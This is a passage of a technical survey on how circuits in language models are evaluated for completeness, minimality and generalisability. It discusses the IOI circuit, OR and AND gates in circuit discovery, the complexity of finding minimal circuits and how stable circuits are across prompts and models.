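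The method requires a researcher to choose which parts to remove. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach to circuits for telling living from non-living things, removing the whole circuit and running the same automatic search on what remains. In four models, the search found no compact replacement that could do the task. This is evidence against a second self-contained circuit, but, as the paper acknowledges, the search could miss a backup spread over many edges.

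### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers now use a second definition of completeness. Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit itself and measure how much of the performance remains:

(F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

This completeness score is the normalised faithfulness ratio applied to the circuit's complement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* pairs it with the circuit's own faithfulness, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A lower completeness score is therefore better, despite the name.

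The second definition needs only one ablation, but it is much weaker than Wang's because it checks only one of the 67 million subsets, the one where K is the whole circuit. In that case C∖K is empty and Wang's incompleteness score becomes |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which is the numerator of the formula above apart from its sign.

That one subset is enough to catch the plain OR example, because removing C₁ leaves C₂ working and the score is 1. It is not enough if the two alternatives share a component. Suppose a model succeeds if A works and at least one of B₁ and B₂ works, or A AND (B₁ OR B₂). A researcher proposes the circuit {A, B₁}. Its four subsets give the following results, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

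| Removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that the circuit is faithful. The last row shows that it fully satisfies the second definition, because the model can't succeed without A. Removing B₁ alone is the only test that reveals that B₂ is missing.

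Real circuits may well be structured this way. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and their backups rely on a signal from the S-inhibition heads to steer them away from the wrong name. A circuit with the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but no backups would probably pass the second test, since removing that circuit would leave the backups without the signal. The score can also be 0 because the remaining components cancel each other out.

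The completeness test can be easy to pass. Marks and colleagues eliminated a model's performance on subject–verb agreement by ablating only a few sparse autoencoder features, but they needed about 100 features and error terms to reproduce most of that performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. A very small circuit can therefore score well on completeness while explaining little of the behaviour. Wu and Barez found that the rest of the model scored uniformly low after they removed a circuit, regardless of which method had produced the circuit or how faithful it was. On multiple-choice questions, the rest of the model scored about 0.1 to 0.2, much like random circuits. They call this a test of necessity, which seems a better name, because passing it shows only that the model needs something in the circuit. The circuit may still lack other parts that the model uses.

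*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the same idea into a statistical test of whether the complement's output is independent of the model's. Other uses of "completeness" have less to do with missing parts. The "completeness score" of an attribution graph measures a share explained. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the word for whether a set of heads still works on prompts that were not used to choose it, which is a question of generalisability.

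### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why automatic methods leave out alternatives. They treat a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Researchers can test an input by noising, which corrupts it in a normal run, or by denoising, which restores it in a run on an altered prompt. In both cases they keep the input if the output changes.

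Which inputs they find depends on the gate. With two inputs that are 1 normally and 0 when corrupted, the gates give these outputs:

| Gate | Both normal | One corrupted | Both corrupted | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both inputs | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | Both inputs |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both inputs | Both inputs |

Most automatic methods use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. EAP, which estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, misses both inputs. ACDC discards the first input it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the second because the gate now depends on it. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, also tends to keep only one input, because a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful.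 Which one it keeps depends on the random starting values.

This helps to explain why repeated runs of a method can produce different circuits for the same task. Makou and colleagues note a related problem on the IOI task, where different combinations of method and metric find different sets of heads and none recovers the whole published circuit.

Chen and colleagues propose running each method in both directions, noising and denoising, and combining the results. Comparing the two results also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This sorting works only if the two searches keep similar numbers of edges, because if one keeps far more, some ADDER edges will look like AND or OR edges.

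The combined method was tested on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, and completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". For circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, as the analysis predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, the inputs to an OR gate mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the inputs to an AND gate mostly came from heads with different functions. This pattern would be expected if the OR gates were backups.

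The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits overall, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. But faithfulness was unlikely to show an advantage, because a circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to be faithful. A more serious limitation is that they measured completeness by removing the whole circuit, which can miss alternatives that share a component with it.

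Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, but in A AND (B₁ OR B₂) the OR gate feeds into the AND gate. Corrupting B₁ in a normal run changes nothing, because B₂ still works. Restoring B₁ in a corrupted run changes nothing either, because A is still corrupted. The same is true of B₂, so testing one input at a time misses both in either direction. A greedy search with denoising would find both if it restored A first. Combining the two directions therefore recovers many alternatives that noising misses, but it does not guarantee a complete circuit.

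### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can also leave out parts that affect only a few prompts. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on about 0.9% of IOI sentences, so a procedure that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while explaining none of its mistakes. Wang's criterion could miss such an omission even if someone checked every subset, because F averages over all the sentences.

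*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measures agreement separately on the sentences that the model gets right and those that it gets wrong. The test used 884 errors from a pool of 100,000 IOI sentences, along with 10,000 correct answers. Under mean ablation, four circuits gave these results:

| Circuit | Agreement where GPT-2 is right | Agreement where GPT-2 is right by a small margin | Agreement where GPT-2 is wrong |
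|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

The three automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, including on sentences where the model was wrong. Although this objective did not favour correct answers, the resulting circuits still failed to reproduce most of the model's errors.

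The middle column of percentages controls for how strongly the model preferred its answer. A model often prefers a wrong answer by only a small margin, which even a small difference between circuit and model could reverse. The paper therefore paired each error with a correct answer that GPT-2 had preferred by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's. Agreement on these correct answers was lower than on correct answers in general, but still far higher than on the errors. This gap remained in all twelve combinations of IOI circuit and ablation.

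A search for missing attention heads, those whose restoration would recover the errors, added 63 combinations of head and token position to the published circuit's 26. On 26,000 new sentences with 225 errors, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the published circuit's output towards the wrong name, by enough to lose as many correct answers, reproduced only 20%. The choice of heads therefore matters, although the larger circuit has more than three times as many parts.

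Some of the restored heads carry information that the published three-step algorithm does not include. For example, GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney" to "Sara" in a sentence where Courtney "gave a bone to" Sara. Replacing the information that the restored heads took from the object, here "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which are already in the published circuit, since 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared when those heads' outputs were held fixed. The published circuit therefore lacks some of the inputs that lead its heads to select the wrong name.

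The results are less clear on other tasks. In the docstring task, where the model is wrong about 35% of the time, an EAP-IG circuit agreed with the model on 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation. For the published docstring circuit, the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors shrank from 41 to 8 percentage points under resample ablation, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors. It agreed on only 46.7% of correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors, so small margins can account for that gap. On the easier ARC questions, some circuits in Gemma-2 2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching for margin.

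A circuit that reproduces a model's errors does not necessarily contain what causes them. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, adding a fixed adjustment to the score of each answer option raised the circuit's agreement with the full model from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on correct answers, without restoring any part of the model.

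## Minimality: whether anything unnecessary has been kept

A researcher can get a perfectly faithful and complete circuit by keeping the whole model. A minimality test should rule this out by identifying unnecessary parts. But researchers define "unnecessary" in several ways, and some of the definitions conflict with completeness.

### Wang's criterion

The obvious test, removing one component at a time and checking whether the circuit still works, would count backups as unnecessary. In the earlier OR example, a complete circuit must contain both chains, C₁ and C₂, but it still works after any one component is removed.

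Wang and colleagues therefore test each component v after removing some other set of components, K, from the circuit. The minimality score is

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|,

and C is minimal if, for every v in C, there is some K that makes the score large. In the OR example, if v is in C₁, the researcher can choose K = C₂. With C₂ gone, the circuit succeeds with v and fails without it, so the score is 1.

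For most of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose other heads of the same class as K. Four of their results show the range:

| Head tested | Removed first (K) | Logit difference with the head | Without the head | Score as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate-token head | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| A negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
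| An S-inhibition head | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| A backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head scored at least 1% of the model's normal logit difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the heads they interpreted were irrelevant, although some contribute little.

A 1% threshold is weak evidence that nothing unnecessary has been kept. The criterion requires only one favourable set K, and each head has 2²⁵ possible sets, or about 34 million. A head with a trivial role could well reach 1% under one of them. The scores would be more informative if compared with those of heads drawn at random from the 118 outside the circuit. Two of the eight backup heads only just reached 1%, and Wang and colleagues note that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. *Hypothesis Testing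 the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test for surplus edges.

Because the score is an absolute value, a head also passes if it makes the circuit worse. This is intentional for the negative name movers, but one of the three ordinary name movers passes in the same way. With the other two removed, removing it raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which doesn't fit its role in the explanation, where it promotes the right name.

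### Four definitions based on faithfulness

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a pass/fail test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence from the model is below a threshold. They define four kinds of minimal circuit, all of which have to pass the test. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
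- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it fail.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components, of any size, makes it fail.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit in the model has fewer components.

A circuit that meets one of these definitions also meets the weaker ones. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the differences with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, so the output is always x₂. A circuit passes if it outputs x₂ on every input when the components outside it are set to 0.

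| Circuit | Strongest definition it meets | Why it goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | v₆ can go |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | v₁ alone is smaller |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | |

Wang's criterion doesn't fit on this scale. In the OR example, the circuit with both chains passes Wang's test but isn't even quasi-minimal, because it still works after any single removal. Under the stricter definitions, one of the two chains is surplus, but completeness requires both.

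The IOI circuit has the same problem. The naive 13-head circuit is a subset of the published circuit and is closer to the model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. The naive circuit therefore meets any threshold on the gap that the published circuit meets, so the published circuit can't be subset-minimal. By that definition, 13 of its heads are unnecessary, including the ten negative and backup name movers.

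The right definition depends on whether the explanation needs to include backups to serve its purpose. Hadad and colleagues' definitions work with any pass/fail test, so a researcher could require the circuit to be both faithful and complete, then look for the smallest one that passes. This would keep both chains in the OR example but would not help when parts of the model cancel each other out.

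### Parts that cancel

Suppose a model outputs s + p − n, where all three parts equal 1 on every input in the task, so its output is always 1. Ablating a part sets it to 0, and a circuit counts as faithful if its output is within 0.5 of the model's.

| Parts kept | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| s, p, n | 1 | Yes |
| s, p | 2 | No |
| s, n | 0 | No |
| p, n | 0 | No |
| s | 1 | Yes |
| p | 1 | Yes |
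| n | −1 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

Removing any one part from the full set breaks the circuit, but removing p and n together does not. The full set is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal. A search that removes one part at a time would stop immediately and return the whole model.

The smallest faithful circuits are {s} and {p}. The circuit {s} also passes Wang's completeness test. If nothing is removed, the circuit and the model both output 1. If s is removed, both output 0, because the circuit is empty and the model outputs p − n = 0. The incompleteness score is 0 in both cases, although the model computes p and n on every input and {s} leaves them out. A smallest faithful circuit therefore need not describe what the model does, even if it is complete by Wang's definition.

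The circuit {p} also passes the completeness test, because s − n is 0 too. The full set passes because it is the whole model. All three circuits also pass Wang's minimality test with the largest score one could ask for, since removing any part changes the output by 1. So faithfulness, completeness and minimality together don't distinguish between {s}, {p} and {s, p, n}, which are three different explanations of where the output comes from.

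Leaving out p and n is a reasonable simplification as long as they cancel on every input of interest and nobody intervenes on one without the other. If another prompt changed n but not p, a prediction based on {s} would be wrong.

Hadad and colleagues use a similar network in one of their proofs. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. On inputs between 0 and 1, the first ReLU alone matches the model as well as the plain x does. On the input −1, the model and the plain x both give −1, but the ReLU gives 0. Including negative inputs in the test therefore rules out the circuit made of the first ReLU alone. But the two ReLUs cancel on every input, so comparing the plain x with the model's output would never reveal them.

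Cancellation in real models is usually partial. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative name movers from the IOI circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, against 3.56 for the full model. The negative heads normally offset part of the other heads' effect, so a circuit can get closer to the model by leaving out both negative heads and some of the heads they offset, as the naive circuit does.

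### Searching for the smallest circuit

Many automatic methods start with the whole model and remove components one at a time, keeping any whose removal would make the circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Each remaining component was kept because removing it made a larger circuit unfaithful, so under a monotonic test, removing it from the final circuit must do the same, even if other components are removed with it. Without monotonicity, the search can repeat its passes until no single component can be removed, but this guarantees only local minimality and can take about n²/2 tests for n components.

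The usual faithfulness tests are not monotonic, so adding components to a circuit that passes can make it fail. If the threshold for the IOI task were a gap of 0.2, the naive circuit would pass, the published circuit that contains it would fail, and the whole model would pass again. Hadad and colleagues require proof that the circuit matches the model over whole ranges of inputs and replacement values, which makes their test monotonic under some further conditions.

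A subset-minimal circuit may still be much larger than the smallest one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse how hard it is to find the smallest. They study multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the components and zero-ablating those outside the circuit. They ask whether a network has a faithful circuit of at most a given size.

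For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a counterexample among all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. They also find that the problem remains hard for shallow networks.

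By contrast, a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy to find. The researcher numbers the neurons and looks for a point where removing the first k leaves the circuit faithful but removing the first k + 1 does not. Neuron k + 1 is necessary to what remains. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The method guarantees only that this one neuron is necessary, so all the others in the circuit could be surplus.

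Adolfi and colleagues infer that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They suggest that this explains why automatic methods return circuits with unnecessary parts, and why the results vary so much between tasks and settings. The explanation is plausible, but the proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests they don't. Many NP-complete problems have solvers that work well in practice, and the single-input version can be translated into a form these solvers accept. How hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size is still an open question.

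A heuristic search that finds a faithful circuit gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues also compute a lower limit by looking for small groups of components whose removal breaks the whole model. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each group. For example, if removing a and b together breaks the model, and so does removing c alone, then every faithful circuit has at least two components. On small image classifiers, with groups of up to three components, the size of the circuit from the one-at-a-time search sometimes matched the lower limit, which proves that the circuit was as small as possible.

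Proving that a single part is unnecessary can be hard. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related problem of removing inputs to a system without changing its decisions. If the system is described compactly and every combination of inputs is possible, checking whether one input can be removed is coNP-complete. There may be no short proof that the input is unnecessary, although one counterexample is enough to show that it matters.

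In one of Simas's examples, a decision tree recognises handwritten digits from images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to determine every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images, the smallest sufficient set has 15 blocks. For each of the four extra blocks, two images that differ only in that block get different predictions. Simas used the tree's structure to establish this without checking every image. Similarly, a circuit component that is unnecessary on the tested prompts may be needed on others.

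### Heads, edges, neurons and features

A circuit's size also depends on what counts as one part. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues count a head at each token position as a separate node, which gives 1.1%. The 26 heads have 885 edges between them, counting three for each pair in different layers, which is less than 3% of the model's 32,000 edges. None of these figures includes the MLPs.

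Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues' *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* treats circuit discovery as an optimisation problem over edges. The Edge Pruning circuit for the IOI task has about 260 edges, but its size can't be compared directly with that of a 26-head circuit because edges and heads are different units.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows how much the choice of unit can affect a circuit's size. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLPs' output vectors, although both describe the same MLPs and the same behaviour. A matrix mixes the hidden neurons' activations to form each output vector, so a neuron that adds 1 to each of 500 output coordinates would count as one node in the hidden layer but 500 in the output. The paper's explanation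 is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, so single neurons can have distinct roles, whereas nothing encourages single output coordinates to have them.

Circuit size also depended on how the nodes were chosen. With integrated gradients, which estimates a node's importance by averaging gradients at several points between two prompts, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. This difference disappeared with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when computing gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. An apparent advantage of sparse autoencoder features over neurons can therefore come from the method used to choose the nodes.

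Counts of neurons and learned features are hard to compare, because the error left over by a sparse autoencoder can enter the circuit as a single node, however much information it contains. The count of 200 neurons also leaves out the attention heads, just as the IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs, so neither number is the size of a whole mechanism.

Some behaviours may not have a small circuit of heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies models that read a list of sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads copy the labels of examples in the same class as the new sentence. Another two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label. The paper measures the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

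Removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The difference between removing heads singly and together was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, where none of 288 heads in the upper layers changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats when removed alone, but removing a set of 24 brakes raised it by 1.90 nats. Testing one head at a time would therefore make nearly all these heads look unnecessary.

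The paper acknowledges that its circuit is not sparse in the usual sense, because the intact model still works without any one reader or brake. It therefore describes whole populations instead of a minimal set of heads. It does not apply Wang's test, which checks whether a head becomes necessary once other heads are removed. The paper argues that the populations are large because no head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The actual number is higher. When the new sentence changes class, 14 heads account for half of the change in the margin, and 46 account for 80%.

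Removing 17 of the 20 main readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The 17 therefore seem to carry information that the other three lack, even though the model can do without any one of them.

It is also unclear where the circuit should end. A wider search expanded the initial set of 67 heads to 79, which kept about 60% of the margin on prompts with arbitrary labels. Tests with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", added another 110 heads, for a total of 189 out of 1,152. The 79-head set therefore leaves out part of the behaviour. The added heads barely matter on prompts with arbitrary labels, according to the paper, yet the 189-head circuit's margin on those prompts was well above the full model's, because the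 circuit leaves out other heads that work against the answer. Scores that combine faithfulness over a range of sizes avoid picking one cut-off, but they can rank circuits fairly only if the circuits have the same kind of parts. Description length, which counts bits instead of parts, is one proposal for comparing circuits with different kinds of parts.

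## Generalisability: which inputs and models an explanation covers

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores all describe one model on one set of prompts. Researchers who say that an explanation generalises can mean four different things, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The circuit holds on new prompts of the same kind | Score it on held-out prompts, and repeat the search on fresh samples to see whether the same circuit comes back |
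| It holds on reworded or harder versions of the task | Run the unchanged circuit on each version and compare it with a circuit found on that version |
| It holds on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs | Search for inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree, and report the worst cases |
| It holds in other models or training runs | Repeat the search in each model and match components by what they do |

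A circuit found in one model can't be run in another, because a head's number records only its position in the network. The sixth head of layer 9, for example, may have unrelated functions in two training runs. Testing whether an explanation covers other models therefore requires searching for the circuit in each model separately and comparing the results.

### New prompts of the same kind

A researcher can check a finished circuit by scoring it on prompts that played no part in the search. This shows whether the score holds up, but not whether another sample of prompts would have led to another circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, study that second question. Let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the model's output on prompt x when edge e carries the value it has on an altered prompt x′. The quantity of interest is the edge's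 average effect over all prompts of the kind,

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)].

Researchers have only a finite sample, so they average over that and keep the edges that score highest.

For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly, one edge and one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. It often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with EAP, which uses gradients. Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is enough to distinguish strong edges from weak ones, but edges near the cut-off can easily move above or below it, which changes the circuit.

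The team then repeated entire searches on three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by bootstrapping the original dataset, generating new datasets and paraphrasing the prompts. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts with replacement, so each repeats some of the original prompts and lacks others. They compared two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They defined circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

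| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.56 means that they share 72% of their edges. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. Méloux and colleagues think this suggests that the general mechanism is more stable than the list of edges. But the rows don't average over the same tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and circuits for that task had some of the highest errors. High errors also mean that some of the instability is among circuits that explain little of the model's behaviour. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least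 69% of prompts.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For Greater-Than in the same Llama model, the team varied how the search combines scores across prompts and which replacement values it uses. One combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10, and the two shared only three edges. Both disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so different circuits can match the model about equally well.

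Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat every search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, though their own bootstrap average is well below that. They also want researchers to justify their search settings, test alternatives, and repeat the search with weaker and stronger alterations of the prompts. These checks take little compute with fast search methods. However, the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the important edges stay the same and only the less important ones change. Reporting how often each edge recurs would distinguish this from a circuit that changes throughout.

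*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks and five models, and finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Each circuit consists of the top 10% of heads and MLPs. In the median case, components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. When the paper used individual MLP neurons instead, this share was 3.9%.

Circuits made of heads and MLPs shared much the same components across tasks, so their high figure is weaker evidence than it seems that each task has one circuit. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. A coarse circuit can therefore hold across prompts because it contains parts that the model uses for almost everything. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, although few of their neurons recurred from prompt to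 prompt.

### Other wordings of the same task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between versions of a task. They wrote seven versions of the IOI task. One puts Mary first in the opening clause, another puts John first, and a third mixes both orders. The other four add a filler sentence about Mary, replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", use the passive ("John was given a drink by"), or add a third person, so that John and Mary together give the drink to Sam.

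For each version, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then ran each circuit, unchanged, on 200 test prompts from every version and calculated the normalised faithfulness ratio, which is 1 when the circuit matches the model. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gets at least 97.8% of the prompts right in every version. Each column is a circuit, named after the version it came from, and each row is a set of test prompts.

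| Test prompts | Mary first | John first | Both orders | Filler | Letters | Passive | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first | **0.96** | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| John first | 0.86 | **0.90** | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Both orders | 0.87 | 0.87 | **0.93** | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Filler | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | **0.84** | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
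| Letters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | **0.84** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Passive | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.68 | **1.06** | 1.03 |
| Three people | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 | **0.77** |

On every set of prompts, the three-person circuit scores higher than the circuit found on those prompts, or within 0.04 of it. But no other circuit scores above 0.67 on the three-person prompts. The difference is larger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the three-person circuit scores 0.98 on two-person prompts but the two-person circuit scores 0.57 on three-person prompts.

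A likely reason for the one-way transfer is that the harder task includes the easier one. To rule out two givers, a model needs whatever it uses to rule out one, and probably something more. A search on the harder prompts finds both parts, but a search on the easier prompts need not include the extra one. Rai and colleagues note that two different mechanisms that share some parts could also produce one-way transfer.

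Some of the unevenness comes from the method. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scores lower than the target version's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. Circuits therefore transfer easily to a version for which the search found a poor circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from passive prompts scores only 0.52 on passive prompts, while the circuit from John-first prompts scores 0.85 on them, so the search missed a better circuit of the same size. The rule can also count overshooting a score of 1 as success. On Qwen's passive prompts, the Mary-first circuit fails with a score of 0.93 because the passive circuit scores 1.06, although the two are about equally far from 1.

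Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions across four tasks and three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. These seven pairs are the best evidence that a model handles versions of the same task differently. Three of them come from the IOI task, where the circuits for names and letters failed to transfer in either direction in all three models.

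Comparing lists of edges is a poor substitute for running the circuits. Circuits from two halves of the same version's prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so edge overlap did not distinguish between these two groups. The index was lower, at 0.30 to 0.48, for the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred.

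Searching for a circuit on a mixture of prompts, in the hope of finding a more general one, can combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama, the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges (98%) also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. Good scores on a wide range of prompts therefore don't show that the model handles them all in the same way.

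Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used their explanation of the IOI task to design prompts that should make GPT-2 small fail. If the model identifies the giver by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause mistakes. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences, and its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the model ranked the wrong name higher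 only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the mistakes.

This is a successful prediction about the full model, which is a rarer kind of evidence than an ablation score. However, the three-step rule gives no answer on these prompts, while the model still ranked the right name above the other 76.6% of the time, so the rule leaves out something the model uses to distinguish the two repeated names. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

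Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts. One set mentions Mary twice and another mentions her three times. These are the average logit differences:

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
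| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

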